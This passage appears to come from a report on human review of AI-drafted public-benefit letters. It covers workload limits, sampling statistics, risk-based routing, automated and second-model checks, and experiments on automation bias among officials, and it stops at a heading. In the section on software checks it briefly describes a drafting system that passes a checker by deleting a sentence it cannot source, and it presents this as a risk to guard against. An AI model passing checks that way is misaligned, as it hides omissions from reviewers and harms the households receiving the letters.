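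There is much less evidence on where to set the workload limit. The FDA found almost no relation between review time and accuracy, but its study had only 12 screeners, whose median times ran from 46 to 148 seconds. Differences between fast and slow screeners are weak evidence of what happens when the same person speeds up. The screeners were also not working on the study full time, so it can't show how accurate someone is on the two-hundredth case of the day.

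### Whether 100 is too many

The limit of 100 has a weak basis. Gutierrez (2016) reports in *Cytology Workload Issues* that it came from expert opinion. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that the original numbers were "just decided upon without any scientific backing". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later timed 102 screeners and found a median time of about 4.8 minutes for a full look. A limit based on the median gives half the screeners less time than they usually take. Gutierrez noted that basing the limit on slower screeners, at the 75th percentile, could mean lowering it below 100.

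The American Society of Cytopathology considers 100 slides a day too high for machine-guided work. Its 2011 recommendations, which Elsheikh (2012) presented to the federal advisory committee, limit the laboratory average to 70 slides a day by the FDA's count and screening to seven hours a day. That allows six minutes per counted slide instead of 4.8. The society also wants screeners to examine in full at least 15% of machine-guided slides or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings, whichever is higher, because full examinations become rarer as workload rises. Elsheikh argued in CAP Today, a pathologists' magazine, that faster screening cancels out the accuracy gained from the machines.

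Others have objected that the limit is too strict. Some laboratory directors told Bredt that certain screeners work better above 100 because they get into a rhythm. Roberson objected that the rule predates automated screening and asked for flexibility to adapt it. Birdsong (2012), speaking for a group of professional societies, asked regulators to reassess the limits for automated systems by their effect on detection and to make them easier to revise when good evidence appears. Birdsong's request is the most sensible of these, since it could lead to a higher or lower limit.

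States may set stricter limits. California allows 80 slides a day. New York also allows 80 for Pap tests, and a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced screener with a documented record of accuracy. Revisions proposed in August 2026 in New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would raise the limit to 100 for everyone and end the special approval. The 100 would apply to eight hours spent examining slides, excluding breaks and other duties, so a screener who examines slides for six hours could do 75, compared with 60 under the present rule.

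The minimum average time per slide would fall from six minutes to 4.8. The proposal would keep the personal limits and regular assessments, but a director would no longer need to justify letting a screener go past 80 slides. The state took comments until 4 September, according to Wadsworth Center's *Laboratory Standards* page.

### A limit for AI drafts

An office can copy most of the structure of the cytology rule but none of its numbers. Slides are fairly alike, and everything a screener needs is on the glass. A reviewer has to compare each letter with a file that may hold one payslip or a year of invoices, so the office needs to count work in units of time. In the benefits office, one unit is 20 minutes, the time a full check of a standard letter takes. Six hours of checking a day gives 18 units.

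| Check | Minutes | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter check of an approval | 5 | 0.25 |
| Full check, standard letter | 20 | 1 |
| Full check, self-employed applicant | 45 | 2.25 |
| Partial check of passages that software has flagged | 10 | 0.5 |
| Partial check followed by a full one | 30 | 1.5 |

A reviewer might do 16 partial checks, four partial checks that lead to full ones, and four full checks from the start. That is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 units for 24 letters.

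Counting a partial check as half a unit is the riskiest rule in the table. If every letter got only a partial check, a reviewer could approve 36 a day, double the limit for full checks, just as the cytology limit doubled from 100 slides to 200. The office should allow the half unit only after testing partial checks on letters whose errors it already knows, including omissions, which software may not flag. Adopting the society's 15% minimum for full checks would add some protection. The minimum would apply in the benefits office because twice its 5% error rate is 10%.

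A workload clause could read:

1. No reviewer checks more than 18 units in a day, or more than three units for each hour spent checking. The limit covers every document the person checks, for any team.
2. The limit is a maximum. Managers may not use it as a quota or in appraisals.
3. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each reviewer, based on the errors the reviewer finds. The supervisor reassesses it every six months, and every three months in the first year with a new AI system.
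4. The document system counts units and hours, and stops assigning drafts when a reviewer reaches the limit.
5. If a reviewer exceeds the limit, another reviewer checks all of that day's documents again.
6. The office repeats its timing study when the AI system or the type of document changes.

The hourly limit in line 1 prevents a reviewer from reviewing 18 letters in one morning. Covering every team guards against the spillover Huang found in the appeals courts, where a surge of deportation cases led the courts to scrutinize civil cases less closely. The three-month interval in line 3 follows New York's current standard for screeners who start using a machine.

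Lines 4 and 5 come from experience with enforcement. In American laboratories, if a screener exceeds the limit, somebody has to rescreen every slide from that day. Bredt told Paxton that no laboratory had ever caught such a case before the inspection, because staff checked the total against 100 and didn't work out the hourly rate. A document system can calculate that rate for every reviewer throughout the day. Letters that have already gone out still need the second check, since the office can correct a wrong refusal if it finds the mistake in time.

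Line 2 is the hardest to enforce. Elsheikh reports that some laboratories replaced quotas with "productivity expectations" for each screener, which inspectors don't usually treat as illegal. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the legal maximum as their personal limit, so the personal limits mostly had no effect. An office can watch for the same drift by checking whether most of its reviewers reach exactly 18 units every day. If they do, either managers are treating the limit as a quota or the office has too few people.

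The benefits office with 25 reviewers has too few. Under the limit, they check about 8,250 standard letters a month, and the other 3,750 wait. After three months the backlog is 11,250 letters, about six weeks' work for the whole team, and someone will propose raising the limit. At 27 letters a day the backlog would stop growing, but each check would again take 13.75 minutes, and 198 errors a month would reach households.

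## Reading every draft, sampling, or checking by machine

The benefits office with 25 reviewers can't give all 12,000 letters a 20-minute check, but it can choose which letters get one. Suppose 5,000 of them refuse, cut or reclaim a benefit, or grant one that the office might later reclaim, and the other 7,000 are ordinary approvals. Full checks on the 5,000 take 1,667 hours a month, and five-minute checks on the approvals take 583. Extending the check to 20 minutes for 299 randomly chosen approvals adds 75 hours. The total is 2,325 hours, or 85% of the team's 2,750, so the queue stays stable without hiring.

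This plan combines reading every letter with sampling. An office can also let software choose which letters a person sees, or let it do part of the checking.

### Full reading, for decisions about one person

A manager can use a random sample to estimate how good the average letter is, but sampling won't correct a wrongful refusal in a letter nobody reviewed. The office also has a duty to give reasons to each household individually. Every letter that refuses something or takes it away should therefore get the full check, even after a year of samples without errors.

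The main argument against this is that it finds few errors for the time it takes. At 20 minutes a letter, the office would spend 4,000 hours to find 480 errors, or more than eight hours for each, and 19 of every 20 letters would have been fine. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a law professor's case for using AI in government, Caputo (2026) describes mass decision-making as "a statistical system with error and bias rates" that officials could estimate by sampling. Caputo adds that correcting one official's decision on appeal does little for later cases, while correcting an algorithm improves every case it handles.

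That is a good reason to log the type of every error, so the office can fix the prompt instead of correcting the same sentence 40 times. It is a weaker reason to stop reading the drafts, because fixing the prompt doesn't help people who already have their letters.

### What a clean sample shows

If 1% of letters contain an error, the chance that 299 randomly chosen letters are all clean is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. An office that finds no errors in 299 random letters can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 2%, it needs 149 error-free letters, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of letters checked.

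The sample size hardly depends on the volume, so 299 letters serve about as well for 120,000 as for 12,000. This makes sampling attractive for reminders, acknowledgements and other short notices that resemble each other and whose errors a second letter can correct. At 20 minutes each, 299 checks take about 100 hours, less than a month's work for one reviewer. Reviewers should check the sample before the batch goes out, so that the office can hold it if they find a problem.

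If the reviewers find one error in 299, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Supporting "below 1%" with one error requires a sample of 473. An office that discards the first sample and draws a new one has not shown that the rate is below 1%, because repeated draws will eventually produce a sample with no errors.

Even after a clean sample, an error rate just under 1% could mean up to 70 wrong letters among the 7,000 approvals, and nobody would know which ones. The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the letters they open. If they find 80%, a clean sample of 299 supports only a rate below 1.25%. The sample can also miss errors concentrated in a small group. The office sends 600 letters a month to self-employed applicants, and a sample of 299 from all 12,000 would include about 15 of them. Fifteen clean letters are compatible with an error rate as high as 18%, so a group with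 unusual cases needs its own sample. Sampling also has to start again when the office changes the model, prompt or standard form.

Sampling suits summaries of public comments for the same reason, with one exception. The US air quality rule for fine particles drew 700,000 comments, according to Caputo. An official could read 299 at random and check whether the AI summary covers each one's point. If it always does, few comments contain anything the summary missed. But if a single engineer noticed a fatal flaw in the rule, the sample has about a one in 2,300 chance of including that comment, so somebody has to look for such comments separately.

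Reviewers who spot-check a long document are sampling too, often without realising it. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes the problem using three numbers: how many claims a document contains, how many the checker examines, and how many are false. A reviewer who checked ten random references from the 67 in South Africa's draft AI policy would have had a 36% chance of missing all six known fakes. With the same six fakes in a list twice as long, the chance would have been 62%. AI systems make long documents easier to produce, so a spot check of fixed size becomes weaker evidence that a document is accurate.

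### A review share written into law

None of the AI rules compared earlier sets the share of decisions a person must check, but an older American law on disability benefits does. State agencies decide whether applicants count as disabled, and the federal government pays. Section 221 of the Social Security Act, reproduced on the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations* page, requires federal staff to review at least 50% of favourable decisions before anyone acts on them. Where feasible, staff must choose the decisions "most likely to be incorrect".

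The Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to sample the disability decisions most likely to be wrong, according to *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), a page of its operating manual. The agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives the results for fiscal year 2024. Reviewers examined 265,611 approvals under the main insurance programme, or 51.1% of the total. They returned 4.4% to the states for correction, and the agency expected 1.8% to become denials. Across all programmes, the reviews and the appeals they caused cost $74 million and saved an estimated $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes, or about $12 for each dollar spent.

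These decisions were made by people rather than drafted by AI, and the savings reflect the price of a lifetime pension more than the value of checking. A fixed share is still useful in a sign-off rule. Managers under pressure can't let coverage fall to 30% without breaking the law, and the agency reports the figures to Congress. The law doesn't set how thorough each review must be, so a rule that sets a share also needs a minimum checking time.

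The 4.4% return rate also doesn't apply to the half that nobody reviewed, because the model is designed to pick doubtful cases. The agency measures the states' accuracy through separate quality reviews. An office that routes drafts by risk likewise needs a random sample to estimate how often errors occur, in addition to the targeted selection that catches them.

The rule protects the programme's money much more than it protects applicants. Review is compulsory for approvals but discretionary for denials. A state must correct any errors found in denials, but they don't count against its accuracy score. An office worried mainly about wrongful denials would apply the fixed share to denials.

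### Sending the doubtful drafts to people

In risk-based routing, software estimates how doubtful each draft is and a person reads only the doubtful ones. This should catch the most errors per hour of checking, and UK government guidance describes a similar approach. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, showed that how well routing works depends on details that few offices write down.

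Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke tried eight reasonable set-ups, for example with or without worked examples, or with a step of written reasoning before the answer. All eight agreed with human coders between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, so a manager would have had little reason to prefer one on accuracy. Yorke then flagged for human review any answer whose score, a probability extracted from the model's output, was below 0.99. This rule flagged 0.9% of the answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. At those rates, checking the flagged letters among the benefits office's 12,000 would take 36 hours a month under the first set-up and 1,640 under the second.

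In the default set-up the rule did fairly well. It flagged 36% of the answers, and the unflagged ones were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% overall, so the flagged third held about two-thirds of the mistakes. With the reasoning step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the answers it let through were no more accurate than the whole set. Yorke warns that the software may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Either way, an office that relied on the rule and switched on the reasoning step would have lost nearly all its human review while accuracy looked unchanged.

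Yorke also read 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight, but don't consistently call for reports on how a score is extracted or how a threshold affects the number of cases people see. An office should therefore record the routing rule, the threshold, the model version and who may change them, and check the share of cases flagged every week, giving sudden drops the same attention as sudden rises.

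A tool's stated confidence can help reviewers decide which items to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. When the tools stated no confidence, a person had to check everything. When they had to cite a source and state a confidence for each item, the share needing a check fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 set-ups. The study has a single author, and most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The gain also depended on the task. For summaries of long documents, stated confidence separated right from wrong barely better than chance, which suggests it would be a poor way to choose which case summaries to check.

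Routing letters by the facts of the case is more stable. The benefits office could send a reviewer every letter where income is within 5% of the limit, the applicant is self-employed or the household has more than five members. Those triggers don't change when a supplier updates its model. They miss errors in ordinary-looking cases, so reviewers should also check 299 random unflagged letters each month.

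### What software can settle

Some checks need no judgement. A program can look up whether a reference exists, recalculate an appeal deadline, add up a column or compare the income limit in a letter with the one in force on that date. It does this for every draft, and fatigue does not affect the results.

A figure can appear in the file and still be the wrong one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numbers in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. Such a program would also accept last year's income in a refusal letter if last year's payslip was in the file.

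Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter program, with fixed rules and no AI model, that also tests whether the words around a number point to the right source. Of the 85 numbers it certified, human annotators could trace 78, or 92%. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also traceable. A pass is useful, but a failure means only that a person should check the number. The rules could probably work better on benefits letters, because payslips have labelled fields and research files often don't.

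AI models can evaluate text that fixed rules can't, but they are unreliable at catching defects an office could have defined in advance. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), researchers altered 24 dossiers about computer networks so that each contained one visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24, while a short rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six clean ones. The comparison favored the checker, because the researchers had written its rules for exactly those defects and the verifiers were small models. An office that already knows its common mistakes would still do well to write a rule for each.

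A check can be correct and still test the wrong thing. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, what the tool tests, and the tool's verdict. The verdict can be reliable about what was tested even if nobody has compared that with the claim. For example, a program might confirm that a letter to a family of five accurately quotes the income limit for a single person, without checking whether that limit applies to the family.

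The gap widens when the drafting system can retry until it passes, because it may pass by changing what the text says. If a sentence about a disabled child keeps failing because the checker can't find the source, the system can pass by deleting the sentence. Offices should keep the failed drafts and show the reviewer what changed between attempts.

### Asking a second model

Another AI system could be asked the remaining questions, which are whether the rule fits the case and what the draft leaves out. If two checkers each miss one error in five and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 25 gets past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing.

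Models tend to miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger between accurate models, and between models from one developer. Buying the checker from a different company might therefore help, although *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, and passing cases on to a second judge gained little. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with each other on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different label, but they ran on one model, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

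A model is even less suited to checking its own draft. In Ahuja's tests, a second pass more than doubled the running time and didn't improve accuracy, although the tool's citations became slightly more reliable.

For letters, an office can therefore use a second model to list facts in the file that the draft doesn't mention, and a reviewer can decide whether they matter. The office shouldn't use the model's approval to release a letter or shorten the check until it has tested the model on letters with known errors. Such a model would quite possibly have flagged the disabled child, and a false alarm takes a reviewer only a minute to dismiss.

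### The case for more machine checking

Caputo is more optimistic, with some reason. Courts, legislators and the public often can't follow a complex decision, so they check whether the agency followed the procedure instead. An AI system that has read the whole record could show a legislator which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the result changes without them, or show a refused claimant what evidence was missing. Caputo wants judges to presume that an agency's AI-assisted work is technically sound if the agency has documented, tested and monitored the system and independent auditors have confirmed it.

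The plan rests on the claim that "verification is generally cheaper than generation". In the benefits office, this holds if generation means a caseworker writing for 45 minutes, but not if it means an AI draft that takes five minutes. Caputo accepts that the claim could fail, and says the proposal becomes one more layer of procedure if auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems.

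The deeper worry is that an official will approve a decision by relying on checking software nobody has verified. One AI system explains the decision, another confirms that the explanation matches the record, and the official signs because both agree. Caputo proposes auditors outside the agency, but they would need more technical staff than they have now. An office can start sooner by testing all its checking software on known errors, as it would test a second model.

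### When the human check makes the result worse

If AI drafts become very accurate, a reviewer might make more letters worse than better. The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Where the AI was better than the people, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people with AI 69%, and people alone 55%.

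Most of those systems predate modern language models. The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, draws on 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers spot-checked only a small part of that work.

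The benefits office can calculate when this would happen to it. Its reviewers remove 480 errors a month. To cancel that out, they would have to spoil 480 of the 11,400 correct letters, or 4.2%, which seems unlikely for people with the file open. If only 0.5% of drafts contained an error, reviewers would remove 48, and spoiling 0.4% of the correct letters would be enough to cancel that out. The disability reviews show that a reviewer's correction is not always right. The Social Security Administration expected appeals to undo nearly half of the insurance denials its reviewers caused, although some of those applicants may have won with new evidence.

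The office can keep this risk low by having reviewers cite the record that proves a fact wrong before changing it, and by counting false alarms along with errors found. In almost all of the earlier experiments, a person made the whole decision after seeing the AI's answer. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this correlation could reflect other differences between the studies. The office could divide the work this way by having software match the figures while people look for omissions.

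*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that even a perfect automatic check would leave nobody responsible for the text, so a reviewer who adds no accuracy may still be necessary. An office that keeps a reviewer for this reason should say that the reviewer's signature is there for accountability, and stop counting it as an error check.

### Choosing a method

| Document | What a person reads | What software does first | Sample, and when to act |
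|---|---|---|---|
| Letter that refuses, cuts, ends or reclaims something; summary used to decide a case | Every one, in full | Matches figures, dates and limits with the file | A clean sample never shortens the check |
| Ordinary approval | Every one, lighter check | Recalculates the amount | 299 full checks a month; after a serious error, find the cause and recheck similar letters |
| Reminder or notice that is easy to correct | A random sample before the batch goes out | Compares names, dates and addresses | 149 clean letters for a rate below 2%, 299 for below 1%; an error holds the batch |
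| Policy report | Every reference and figure | Looks up whether each reference exists | No spot checks within the list |
| Summary of many public comments | A random sample of comments, plus all technical and legal objections | Groups duplicates | 299 comments; redo the summary if it misses points |
| Other internal drafts, too many to read | The ones that software flags | Flags by the facts of the case, then by stated confidence | 299 unflagged drafts a month; test again after any change of model, prompt or threshold |

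## How to keep reviewers from simply agreeing with the draft

A reviewer can spend the full 20 minutes on a refusal letter and still approve a wrong one, because they read the file with the finished letter already in mind. Experiments with officials suggest the risk depends heavily on what reviewers see and when they see it, and an office can change both.

### Wrong advice followed, and problems nobody flagged

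Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, reports that psychologists call it an error of commission when people follow wrong advice and an error of omission when they miss what the machine didn't flag.

Suppose the benefits office drafts a letter refusing a family because its monthly income is 2,460 and the limit is 2,300. The March payslip includes 300 of back pay, which the office doesn't count, so the family's income under the rules is 2,160 and it qualifies. A reviewer who has the payslip open but still accepts 2,460 makes an error of commission. In another letter the income is right, but the draft doesn't mention that the family could claim a hardship payment instead. A reviewer who doesn't notice the missing option makes an error of omission.

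An official who starts from a blank page has some protection against wrong figures and omissions, because they will probably see the line for back pay while looking for the income, and they have to decide what the letter should cover. With a draft, both tasks look finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes anchoring, the tendency to agree with an AI system's decision more often when it arrives before people have formed their own. It also cites studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A colleague's draft, by contrast, often shows where the colleague was unsure.

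The draft may even change what the reviewer believes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards the chatbot's. A reviewer who approves a refusal may therefore sincerely think they would have refused the family without the draft.

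### What officials do with a machine's advice

The experiments with public officials are less alarming than this suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10, which supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had. The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.

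Few people followed the score. Among 605 citizens in the first experiment, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the shares were 10.8% and 9.5%. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The lowest scorer had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed the lowest scorer when the surname was Dutch and 12.3% when it was Moroccan. This evidence is fairly thin, because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had set the score (6.2% against 12.9%), rather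 than those who thought an algorithm had (10.6% against 11.6%), but the sample was too small to establish whether the two groups really differed.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had selected benefit claims with an algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor. Officials then checked the selected claims by hand, and the data protection authority ruled that their investigations were discriminatory too. Families wrongly accused of fraud had to repay sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

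These civil servants followed the algorithm's advice less often than the consultants' (4.8% versus 8.6%), and they were less likely to dismiss the low scorer with the Moroccan name than the one with the Dutch name (5.0% versus 8.3%). A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference between the two sources of advice was not statistically significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert, but can't say for how long. Some officials may also have given the answers they thought they should give, because a panel linked to the government had invited them.

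Dutch police officers were similarly unwilling to follow a machine blindly. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 officers up to three scenarios each, 294 in all. After a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, a mock AI system recommended where to wait for the fleeing suspects. Some recommendations were places officers would expect, such as a road near the highway after a robbery, and others were less obvious. Officers rated the expected recommendations as more trustworthy, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and tended to follow the recommendations they trusted more. This is confirmation bias more than automation bias, so an officer is unlikely to correct a recommendation that matches the officer's own mistake.

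The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The 1,411 participants, all personnel or banking professionals in Italy and Germany, chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a system that favoured men and Germans. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system.

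In a study summarised by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), participants mostly ignored the AI's advice, but it still affected the outcome because they followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory one they favoured men. The Policy Lab concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

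Caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps relied on AI more. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set in advance how many of the suggestions were correct, from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers got 57% right with the least accurate chatbots (up to 73% correct) and 76% right with the most accurate (at least 96%).

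Wrong suggestions did damage that doesn't show in the averages. On the easy questions, which caseworkers answered best when working alone, a wrong suggestion cut the share of right answers by two-thirds. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hardest questions right even when every suggestion was correct.

### Why the results differ

In the school experiments, the evidence against the score was in the same small table as the score. In the food-stamp experiment, the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. A benefits reviewer is in between, because the evidence exists but may be on page 31 of the file. Reviewers will probably behave more like the school board if contradictions are easy to see.

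People also rely more on advice when they know less. Police officers have firm ideas about how robbers escape, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes. Child welfare workers, who know their cases well, behaved more like the police. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of their discussions and found that the workers disregarded middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. Knowledge does not fully protect people, though, since the food-stamp caseworkers got easy questions wrong that many of them would have got right alone.

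Another limit of the school experiments is that they tested only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human adviser, so someone who accepts both too readily would show no bias. Participants also made one decision each, whereas a reviewer makes up to 18 a day for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may defer more as they get used to systems that are usually right, as has happened in aviation and healthcare.

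The biggest difference between the Dutch studies and letter review is probably the form of the advice. A person can easily ignore a score, but a draft letter is the decision in nearly finished form, and disagreeing with it means work. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, a randomised trial on past cases. Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims edited questions that an AI system had drafted for claimants and employers, and they did no better and worked no faster than colleagues without AI. Their work may have become more alike, which is good if the drafts made weaker staff more thorough but bad if staff stopped looking for anything the drafts had missed. The Dutch results are therefore only mild reassurance for an office that reviews letters.

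### Warnings and explanations have mostly failed

Telling reviewers about automation bias is the easiest remedy, but it probably won't be enough. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and concluded that the bias affects both novices and experts and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attributed it to how people divide their limited attention. According to the summary of their work in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip independent checks most when their minds are already busy. Most of the systems they covered gave short signals or recommendations, so the result may not carry over exactly to letters, though nothing suggests that a long, fluent text is easier to resist.

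A general warning also lowers trust in good drafts as well as bad ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more answered less accurately when the chatbot was wrong and more accurately when it was right. Telling reviewers to be sceptical may help them catch more errors but also lead them to raise more false alarms. A slide about automation bias is not a safeguard, but reviewers still need training in the rules and in what AI drafts tend to get wrong.

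Explanations have a similarly poor record. Selten and colleagues gave some officers a sentence of reasoning with each recommendation, for example that robbers often flee by the highway. Officers rated the unexpected recommendations 4.98 with an explanation and 4.73 without, and the expected ones 5.25 and 5.26. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a larger study might have found a small effect. The Joint Research Centre's participants saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and mostly relied on their own judgment. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

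In its summary of the research, *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can also increase over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Showing the reviewer the payslip makes checking easier, but a paragraph in which the AI system justifies its refusal does not, because the reviewer then has two texts to verify.

### Links to the file

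The most useful explanation links each claim in the letter to the passage that supports it, which the summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilots did not do. The screen should show the passage beside the claim. A footnote number that nobody clicks can do harm, because there is evidence that people treat citations as a sign of accuracy.

Links only help reviewers catch sentences that don't match their sources. In the back-pay case, the sentence about income would link to the March payslip, which does show 2,460, so the reviewer would see two matching numbers and move on. Links also don't help when the draft leaves something out. An office can partly address this by listing the documents in the file that no sentence relies on, so that an unread medical certificate or a second tenancy agreement at least appears on the screen.

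### A view before the draft

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. It is the most promising choice for letters because it can help reviewers catch omissions. A reviewer who first lists what matters from the file alone can then check whether the draft leaves any of it out.

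Reviewers can become attached to their first view. The police trusted advice that matched what they already thought, and the Los Angeles caseworkers, who were wrong half the time on their own, sometimes rejected correct suggestions. The reviewer's note should therefore record facts and their sources, such as "income 2,160, payslips January to March, back pay excluded", and not just "refuse" or "grant". If the note and the draft differ, the reviewer should check the payslip rather than assume either is right. The caseworker's own note of the reason for the decision should also stay hidden until the reviewer has finished, or the reviewer will anchor on that instead.

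The notes are also useful as legal evidence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. If the system locks a reviewer's note before showing the draft, the note is more direct evidence, because it shows whether the reviewer had the right figure and then gave it up.

### Questions, breaks and the price of disagreeing

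The evidence for making reviewers answer specific questions is indirect. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the Joint Research Centre's participants, professionals asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the system. This shows demand for such questions, but not that they catch errors. The questions can only help if the answers aren't in the draft. A reviewer can answer "Is the income correct?" by glancing at the letter, but has to open the payslips to answer "Which payslips include a one-off payment?" The office can take the questions from its error log and change them every month to keep the answers from becoming automatic. Two or three questions are enough, and a longer list could make reviewers stop paying attention, as people do when they keep approving prompts. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

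Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating the people who oversee AI systems, to protect their attention. Rotation and short sessions are both untested proposals, though the link between mental load and skipped checks makes them plausible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) show what happens when reviewers have too little time. They gave four small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating.

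An office could start with one-hour review sessions and check its records to see whether reviewers find fewer errors towards the end. Between sessions, reviewers could write letters without AI, which also helps to maintain their skill. Rotating reviewers between subjects is riskier because it can take experts away from the letters that need them. For example, if the only three people who understand business income spend half their time on other subjects, less able reviewers will check some of the letters to self-employed applicants.

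Returning a draft should be no harder for the reviewer than approving it, but in many offices it is much harder. Approving a letter takes a click, while returning it means filling in a form, having an awkward conversation with the caseworker and adding to the backlog. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair, and were not willing to challenge the organisation's guidelines. The simplest way to make the two choices equally easy is to ask reviewers for the record that supports their decision, whether they approve or return the letter, and to count both as the same amount of work.

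Reviewers should have to give some explanation when they disagree with a draft, because some disagreement is prejudice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants overrode the fair system partly in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred. An office should therefore compare how often reviewers return refusals for different groups of applicants. Reviewers could disagree often overall and still send back doubtful refusals for families with Dutch names while letting similar ones through for families with Moroccan names.

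### One review screen, redesigned

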